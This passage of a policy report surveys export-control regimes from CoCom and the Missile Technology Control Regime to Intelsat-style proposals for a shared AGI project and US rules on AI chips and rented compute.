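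CoCom's rules allowed the sale of ordinary oil and gas equipment, so the Europeans were not breaking them. The United States was trying to enforce a restriction that its partners had never accepted. In its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), the European Community called the new rules unlawful under international law. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". American farmers were still selling wheat to the Soviet Union, which made the British angrier.

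European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The United States responded by banning all American exports to two companies in France, but softened the penalties within about a week, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reported. By November it had imposed penalties on companies in four European countries. Minutes of a White House meeting on 9 November, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, record plans for the allies to agree on what each would say in public. Reagan lifted the sanctions four days later. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

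CoCom survived the quarrel over the pipeline, and its members still agreed that they should not sell military technology to the Soviet Union. But the United States had shown its allies that relying on American parts or designs could put their own contracts at risk. Lind and Mastanduno describe a similar effect in the satellite industry, where foreign companies designed their products without American components to escape US export rules. The American share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

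### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 Soviet buyers began looking for milling machines to make quieter submarine propellers. The machines they wanted could control nine movements at once to cut the curved blades very smoothly. CoCom banned such sales. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and made a secret deal with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, which supplied the computer controls. The buyer was a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

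To get the machines past Japanese export officials, Toshiba Machine described them as simpler ones that controlled only two movements, according to Timewell's *Export control violation case studies* (2026). A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported the sale to CoCom in 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became a scandal only in 1987, after the United States pressed Japan to look again. Lawyers hired by Toshiba found that the subsidiary's top managers had approved the sale. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that the lawyers also found that whistle-blowers had been silenced and records burned.

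Toshiba Machine had earlier turned down Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. French officials defended those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Mastanduno's explanation of why governments complied also suggests that a company has less reason to follow the rules when it sees its competitors breaking them.

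CoCom could not punish anyone, so the penalties came from national governments. Japan barred Toshiba Machine for a year from trading with the communist countries on CoCom's list. A Japanese court convicted the company and two executives, but the time limit for prosecuting the export of the machines themselves had passed. The court gave the executives suspended sentences and fined the company about $16,000, a tiny fraction of the contract's value.

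The US Congress was much harsher. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies. The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing in a paper in the CIA's archives that working with Japan and Norway to improve their controls would do more to prevent another such sale. Both countries tightened their systems.

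The damage from the machines is less clear than the outrage suggested. American defence officials first said that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* noted that US authorities later gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

### How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

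The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on Soviet electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later estimated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had shortened the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates disagree about the size of the lead, and the Pentagon had an interest in showing both that controls worked and that it needed more of them.

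A great deal of Western technology got past the controls. In 1982 a senior CIA official said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the country's militarily significant Western technology. Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Trying out new technology could make factory managers miss their production quotas. At one chemical plant, Soviet managers made the British supplier change an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise.

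It is therefore hard to say how many years CoCom gained. It probably delayed some Soviet weapons, but the same controls would have delayed a country less if it was better at copying and improving the technology it got. This is why Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the American controls on chips for China will work as well.

### Why Wassenaar has no veto over sales

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members no longer agreed on an enemy. They wanted to bring Russia into the world economy, and they closed the committee on 31 March 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began operating in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia, India and South Africa, but not China.

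Wassenaar covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree on lists, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Under CoCom, members were not supposed to approve a sale that another member had refused. Wassenaar requires at most that they consult the other government or tell members about the sale. American officials wanted stricter rules, but their allies were eager to sell more. Russian membership also made a veto less attractive, because under CoCom's rules Russia could have blocked a German sale to Poland.

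Members still need unanimous agreement to change the lists. Russia can therefore stop Wassenaar from adding quantum computers to its list, though it cannot stop Britain from selling one. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Russia has been using its vote to block additions, and members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members also cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and Russia would not vote for its own removal (WorldECR, 2024).

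Some work continues. Members agreed on some changes to the lists in December 2024 and still use the meetings to discuss controls on new technologies. But the process is slow for a field like computing. Even without Russian objections, adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Some members have responded by putting the blocked items on their own national lists. Spain and the Netherlands introduced controls in 2023. France added quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024, and Britain announced similar controls in March. The governments coordinate so that a buyer refused in one country cannot simply order from another. CSIS calls this approach "Wassenaar minus one" because it excludes Russia.

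In September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to take part by letting American companies export certain new technologies without a separate licence to countries with equivalent controls. By then, Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced such controls, according to a CSIS analysis republished by CFISS. India, South Africa and South Korea belong to Wassenaar but were not among them. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and other technologies to the EU's common list. Holland High Tech (2025) cites a report that this was the first time the Commission had acted without international consensus since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

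The exemption works somewhat like Nordhaus's climate club, since countries that accept the controls get easier trade and countries that refuse gain nothing by blocking them. On paper, it is also a form of conditional access. The main weakness is that countries with the same control list can still make different licensing decisions. If Japan and France both require a licence for the same machine, Japan can approve a sale that France would refuse. The governments have not restored CoCom's veto, and they would probably not accept one, given their dependence on trade with China.

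### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In 1987 the United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules cover rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of such rockets and their main parts. As in Wassenaar, each government makes its own export decisions, and other members cannot veto them. The regime now has 35 members.

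The Missile Technology Control Regime faces a problem much like the one with civil nuclear power, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also be the basis for a missile. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had programmes that raised this concern around 1990, and they joined after giving up or limiting them. India joined much later and kept its missiles.

Argentina's air force began developing its most ambitious missile, the Condor II, around 1982, the year of the Falklands War. Argentina had a dispute with Chile and a technological rivalry with Brazil. Iraq provided money, and Egyptian technicians worked on the project in Argentina. The programme survived the return to democracy in 1983, but the funding arrangement later broke down. According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on weapons threats, the new missile regime also made it harder for Argentina to get money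 and foreign expertise.

President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, wanted better relations with the United States. In August 1990 he cancelled a contract with the European group helping to build the missile, and by November he had officially ended the programme, according to a CIA report cited by the Federation of American Scientists. The air force resisted giving up control until 1991. In return for ending the project, the United States supplied Argentina with computer and nuclear technology. It also offered to sponsor Argentina's membership in the regime if Argentina handed over all the sensitive material, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Argentina joined in 1993. In 2000 NASA launched the first observation satellite built entirely by Argentine engineers.

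South Africa had worked with Israel on a rocket that could have launched satellites or carried nuclear warheads. It gave up the rocket after dismantling its nuclear weapons, and joined the regime in 1995. Brazil joined the same year on easier terms. It shelved its missile plans and put a civilian agency in charge of its space programme, but kept developing a satellite launcher.

The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation quoted in doc.surf's *Missile Technology Control Regime*, credits the regime with helping slow or stop these programmes. That is plausible for Argentina, which relied on foreign suppliers. But all three countries were changing governments or foreign policies for other reasons, so they might have given up the programmes without the regime.

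### India's cryogenic engine

India wanted to launch heavier communications satellites, which needed a more powerful engine for the rocket's last stage. It agreed to buy cryogenic engines, and the knowledge to make them, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which must both be kept extremely cold.

The United States argued that the deal broke the missile regime's guidelines, and said all the other members agreed. Neither India nor Russia was a member at the time. In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency, banning American exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them for two years. It did so under American law, since the regime has no penalties of its own. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts that an Indian space official had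 warned colleagues that Russia would be too weak to resist American pressure, but said nobody would listen.

In 1993 Russia gave in and agreed to sell India only finished engines, not the technology to make them. The compromise made it easier for Russia to work with the United States on a space station and to sell commercial satellite launches. India received seven flight-ready engines and began developing its own in 1994. The Indian engine's first test flight failed in April 2010, and its first successful flight was on 5 January 2014.

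Critics of the American position say the engine would have made a poor missile. It takes days to fuel and prepare for launch, as The Wire Science points out, while an army needs missiles that can fire at short notice. India was also already developing solid-fuel missiles, which can stay ready for years. Some Indians suspected that the United States wanted to protect its own satellite-launch business. These are good arguments about this engine, but the American worry about Indian rockets in general was reasonable, because India had used the solid-fuel first stage of an earlier satellite launcher in its Agni missile, first tested in 1989.

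Refusing India the technology probably delayed its engine by years, though not by the full two decades. Indian engineers had Russian engines to study and use on early flights, and Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) describes the Indian engine as based on technology acquired from Russia. The programme also suffered when police arrested one of its leading scientists in 1994 on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. The refusal did not stop India from developing missiles, and by 1996 it had tested one that could carry 500 kilograms about 250 to 350 kilometres.

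The exclusion also left lasting resentment. After a successful launch, a commentary from the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, celebrated the engine as a challenge to the "notorious technology denial regime". India spent twenty years building a substitute, which is strong evidence that exclusion hurt.

### Why three countries gave up and one did not

| | Argentina | Brazil | South Africa | India |
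|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security threats around 1990 | Declining as relations with neighbours improved | No serious threat | Declining after the war in Angola | Pakistan and China |
| Money and technology | Iraqi money and European help | Own money, but needed foreign technology | Own money and Israeli help | Own money, with some foreign technology |
| Offer from the regime's members | Membership and American technology | Membership while keeping a satellite launcher | Membership after ending the programme | No comparable offer in the early 1990s |
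| Domestic politics | Elected president against the air force | Civilian government taking over from the military | Government negotiating the end of apartheid | Broad support for missiles and space |
| Joined | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 | 2016 |

Security threats are the clearest difference. India had fought wars with China and Pakistan, and China already had nuclear missiles. In Verdier's model, restraint would have harmed India far more than it harmed the other three, and the United States was not offering protection that might have offset the harm.

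Money mattered most in Argentina, because a programme that depends on foreign funding can collapse when the funder leaves. Money explains less about South Africa, which had paid for an expensive weapons industry under sanctions. Domestic politics affected the timing. Menem could use the end of the Condor missile programme to bring the air force under control, while an Indian prime minister would have gained little at home by giving up missiles.

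The offer of membership probably did more to complete the dismantling of Argentina's Condor programme than to start it. Menem had ended the programme before the United States offered to sponsor Argentina, but the offer gave him a reason to hand over the remaining material. Brazil's case suggests that a country accepts limits more readily when it can keep a civilian programme. India did not get that choice in 1992, although its cryogenic engine was for a civilian rocket.

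When India finally joined in June 2016, it did not have to give up any of the several missiles it had built, although Argentina had given one up to become a member. By then the United States wanted India as a partner against China and had already helped it win its exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules. Membership also gave India a say over who joins next, including China, which had applied without success in 2004.

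## Intelsat and plans for a shared AI project

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites, let any country buy service on the same terms, whereas members of the missile regime decided which countries could have a technology. But a country's voting power in Intelsat depended on its investment, and the United States began with a majority of the votes.

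### Service for everyone, votes for investors

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, President Kennedy promised a global satellite communications system as well as a Moon landing. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, the United States led in this technology and wanted to use it to win over developing countries. It also wanted to act before AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. AT&T was planning satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because they work with simpler ground stations.

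In December 1961, a UN General Assembly resolution called for satellite communication to be available to all nations "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". It did not settle who would own the satellites. In 1962, the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. The United States then negotiated with a small group of allies instead of through the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

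The resulting *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) took effect in August 1964. All states were to have access to the satellites, and any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could also invest. Each investor's quota set its share of the costs, property and votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

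Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone.

For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, the United States also needed 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it needed some European support. If members could not agree within sixty days, the requirement for some of these decisions dropped to 8.5. European governments could therefore delay those decisions, but could not block them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar report that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

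### The decline of American control

In return for initial control, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later, when its allies expected to have better technology and more bargaining power. INTELSAT's final agreement, reached in 1971, took effect in 1973. It required COMSAT, which had managed the satellites from the beginning, to hand over the job by 1979, and it limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board.

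Substantive decisions now needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their votes. The United States held 40 per cent of the votes, so it could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

The agreement also applied the principle of equal access to pricing by requiring Intelsat to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use, including customers in countries that had not joined. Non-members, however, had no vote and no share of the returns.

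Members had less freedom to build their own satellites. The 1964 agreement aimed at a single global system, and a 1965 presidential directive barred US launches of communications satellites outside that system. Western Europe had no suitable rocket of its own. The United States launched Symphonie, a regional satellite built by France and West Germany, in 1974, but only after the two countries agreed not to use it commercially. Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

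The final agreement placed fewer restrictions on rivals. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the others, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but their findings were only recommendations. Military satellites were exempt. The European organisation Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat too.

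The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but proposed its own system, Intersputnik, in 1968. Nine socialist countries signed its founding agreement in 1971, and each had one vote. Intersputnik stayed small, partly because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and used long-distance links mostly at home. Equal votes also did little to attract members, because a telephone network is more useful when it reaches more people, and Intelsat already covered every inhabited continent.

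Intelsat's equal-price rule became a burden once it had competitors. Suppose it sold eighty circuits across the Atlantic and twenty to Africa, each for $100,000 a year, and a cable company then offered the Atlantic route for $60,000. Matching that price would lose Intelsat $3.2 million a year on the Atlantic route. The rule would then require the same price cut in Africa, where Intelsat had no competitor, losing it another $800,000 a year. Fibre-optic cables began crossing the Atlantic in 1988, and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to subsidise goodwill. Rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

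### Intelsat on the four tests

Intelsat lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental organisation and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It survived a large cut in its founder's votes, but the loss of its technical advantage forced it to change form.

The evidence on proliferation is less useful, because communications satellites were not very dangerous. The rockets that launched them were dangerous, but the 1964 agreement left rockets out of its rules on sharing knowledge. Members could use inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. The 1971 agreement let members use them for other purposes on fair terms. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to spread contracts among members in proportion to their quotas, which probably helped European companies learn the business.

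Customers outside the membership had no right to this information. They could learn how to build and run a ground station and which signals the satellite accepted, but using a telephone circuit taught them little about how to build a satellite. A customer of an AI model can learn more, because they can use the model's answers to help train a competing model.

Intelsat excluded few countries. Algeria, India, Indonesia and Nigeria had all joined by the end of 1965, although poor countries had very few votes. The strongest resentment came from Intelsat's own members. In the early 1960s, European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system. They gave up the idea only because they lacked the technology, and they built a rival system once they could.

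Formal defection was rare, but the rules after 1973 required members to do little more than consult. The United States did more than most to end the single system by openly allowing competitors in 1984.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar present Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that Intelsat shows how a leading country can share a strategic technology, keep most of the control and still gain from the deal. They do not claim that such a project is the best way to govern AGI.

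They emphasise how quickly Intelsat developed. The United States went from the 1962 law to a signed agreement in two years, and Intelsat covered the world by 1969. The founding group was small and postponed the hardest questions. The project also changed the technology, since AT&T would probably have built a different kind of satellite. They suggest that an AI project could similarly favour safer and more useful applications.

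Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea into a detailed plan. Its author, MacAskill, presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member.

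| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | AGI project, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes | Two-thirds of votes, or all but three governors | Majority of votes |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points | As above | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Rival projects | One global system intended | Allowed after consultation | No frontier training without permission |

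The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. With the United States' 52 per cent, they would have 67 per cent, barely above two-thirds, so the United States could need votes from elsewhere if even one founder disagreed. Major decisions would include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model and setting limits on its behaviour.

Another 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the count ignored their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits even that requirement.

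The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it in equal portions and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the total and Kenya about 0.06 per cent. These countries could also use the project's models through servers, with restrictions, and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. In return, the countries would have to stop training frontier models, an exchange of access for restraint like the one in the NPT. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

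Members would accept a similar limit. They would need the project's approval and inspection to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, a threshold the project could change. The arrangement is much more demanding than Intelsat, which never asked its customers to give up building satellites. The arrangement also makes the offer to outsiders less equal, because only members could buy the best chips.

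### Leaks and shared control

When more countries join an AI project, more people are in a position to steal from it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) raises this problem for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The laboratory's staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and a spy could take code or a model before anyone had made it safe. CERN does not face this problem because its physicists have little to keep secret.

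MacAskill and Hadshar's answer is to limit membership, possibly to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, or to give founders full technical access and later members less. Under the 2026 plan, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut the centres down.

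Splitting the weights would protect a stored copy well, but a model that serves customers has to be unlocked and running somewhere, and whoever controls the building where it runs has a better chance of taking it. Encryption also doesn't stop engineers from remembering how the project trained its model. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open how to restrict dangerous capabilities while spreading useful ones. They add that sharing some technology may be desirable because it prevents one group from holding too much power.

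The safeguards are also meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. Bostrom cites the precedent of the 1946 law that cut Britain off from American nuclear work, even though Roosevelt and Churchill had promised in written agreements of 1943 and 1944 to keep cooperating after the war.

A more basic doubt is whether the United States would agree to share control at all. MacAskill replies that it would give up little, since it could decide most questions alone, and that it would gain foreign money and talent and a more secure supply of chips. Allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He concedes that many such threats are far from likely today. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first could dominate everyone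 else, but he thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as another technology like electricity.

The financial argument for sharing the project seems weak. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The United States would then pay at least $520 billion, and the other founders would contribute $150 billion between them. The supply of chips is a stronger reason to share. In the 1960s the United States needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, because international calls required equipment at both ends. Today the United States can serve an AI model abroad without such help, but it can't make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Taiwan perhaps has the most bargaining power, but it is the only major chipmaker that the plan excludes from the founding group.

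### Shareholders instead of member states

Bostrom's alternative is to leave AGI to private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment and describes it as close to the status quo. There could be one leading company or several. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate them but promise not to seize them. Some classes of shares could carry more votes than others, and a company could reserve the class with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

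He argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by one country, even though wealth is very unequal. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 per cent of humanity.

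Bostrom also thinks property rights may protect foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, while the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including a foreigner's. Foreign investors could also have political allies, since American shareholders would lose money in a seizure. But he acknowledges that emergency laws have let the government freeze or seize foreign assets during security crises. Chinese investors would probably need the protection most during such a crisis.

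*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. One is that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise never to nationalise an AI company. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial commitments. That is some evidence, but the government has much less to gain from defaulting on a bond than from taking control of an AGI. The cryptographer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for work that increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answers that they acted under existing rules and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.

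Shareholding also differs from Intelsat in that it doesn't give investors access to the technology. A Brazilian pension fund with shares in an American developer would have a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but Brazilian hospitals would have no right to use the company's models. Iran owned a stake in Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from it. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of the most capable systems, and that a rival such as China might then continue its own programme even if it owned many shares. He expects the chance to share in the profits to make such a rival somewhat less determined to race.

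## US limits on AI chips and computing power

American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the United States decides which countries can buy them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to China, which challenged the controls at the WTO in case DS615. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Framework, or Diffusion Rule. Most of it never came into force, but it is still the most detailed attempt to specify how much AI hardware each country may have.

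### Three groups of countries

The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorts countries as follows.

| Group | Countries | Large orders of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there |
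| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Kenya | Capped, with several ways to get more |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Refused in almost all cases |

The rule measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100, first sold in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s, or fewer if the chips were faster.

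### How Poland could have got more

Poland was in the middle group, although it belongs to both the EU and NATO. Its buyers would have had five ways to get chips, with quantities given here in H100s.

| Route | Limit | Counts against Poland's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement between governments | Up to 100,000 for the whole country | Yes |
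| Approved Polish company | 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Approved company from an allied country or the United States | 7% of the company's AI compute worldwide | No |

A Polish university could buy 500 H100s without a licence. If a Polish cloud company ordered 60,000, the US government would refuse at least part of the order, because it exceeds Poland's entire cap of 50,000. Poland could then sign an agreement to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with American policy. If that doubled the cap, the company could buy all 60,000 chips, leaving 40,000 for other Polish buyers.

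The company could also apply for approved status and get its own quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these quotas are separate from the country's cap. If an American cloud company with two million H100s worldwide also built in Poland, it could install 140,000 there. With the doubled cap, one approved Polish company and this American one, Poland could have had 560,000 chips by 2027. That is more than eleven times the basic cap of 50,000, which was the limit only for a country with no agreement with Washington and no approved companies.

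Approval came with many conditions. A company had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, report its stock of chips twice a year and let American officials inspect its records. A Polish company would also have had to list its customers, and could have lost its approved status if either the US or Poland ended their agreement.

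Even then, an approved company could run the most advanced closed models in Poland and fine-tune them within limits, but it would have needed separate permission to train one there. The rule also required a licence to export such a model's weights, and applications for companies based outside the allied group faced a presumption of denial. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

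The rule was more of a club than a case of conditional access, because companies that met the same security standard got different terms depending on their home country. A French cloud company that met the standard could build data centres in Poland, Kenya and Brazil under a single approval, while a Polish one needed a separate approval for each country and faced a quota in each.

### Objections from allies and companies

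Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the allied group. The day the rule came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected. The division was awkward for a single market because a company's limits could depend on whether it had its headquarters in Warsaw or Berlin. The rule also capped chips for the 19 NATO members outside the allied group, although the United States had promised to defend them.

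The first argument for the rule was that it would limit smuggling. Controls aimed only at China do little if a buyer in Malaysia can import any number of chips and pass them on, whereas a cap on Malaysia limits how many can reach China that way. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argued that the rule would keep frontier training in the United States and make most purchases easier, since the great majority of orders were small enough to need no licence.

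NVIDIA called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China for AI. Microsoft's objection was the most serious, because a cap on American chips achieves little if buyers can get Chinese ones. So far they mostly can't. In September 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Microsoft's warning was stronger for models than for chips, since a country can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.

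The middle-group governments had little time to do more than object. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break US export rules.

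### Separate deals

The administration then negotiated with countries one at a time. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, also announced large purchases.

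The Emirati figure for each year was ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for three years. The real difference was smaller, because the rule would also have let American cloud companies and G42, if approved, install hundreds of thousands of chips. Deliveries were slower than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 and Humain to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Large sites abroad also carry a risk that export rules do not address. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

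The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to reach more countries. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government selects some and supports them with financing and diplomacy. The thinking, as Fedasiuk (2026) sums it up in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, is that the United States should export its compute to everyone except China.

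These are the tailored deals in Thompson and Verdier's model. No published standard sets out what Kenya or Poland would have to do to get the same terms as the United Arab Emirates.

The administration then allowed chip sales to China as well. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with earlier controls, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, a much stronger processor than the H20.

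Besides the cap on volume, the rule in the Federal Register requires exporters to show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer must also screen its users, so that a company barred from buying the chips cannot rent them instead. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for testing on their way to China. It taxes them as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

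A 25 per cent charge does not make a chip safer. The security argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's government saw that dependence as a risk and discouraged companies from buying the chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, describes Beijing as giving up American chips to build its own industry, and American supporters of controls as giving up Chinese revenue to protect the US lead.

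### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Chinese companies had found it easier to rent American chips abroad than to buy them. In August 2026 US officials were mapping how they did so, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of these rentals were legal, and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. In early November NVIDIA imposed its own limit, requiring overseas cloud partners to keep a 51 per cent share for customers from outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

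The government's rule of 19 November regulates the renting of computing power only indirectly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of compute, or about 760 H100s.

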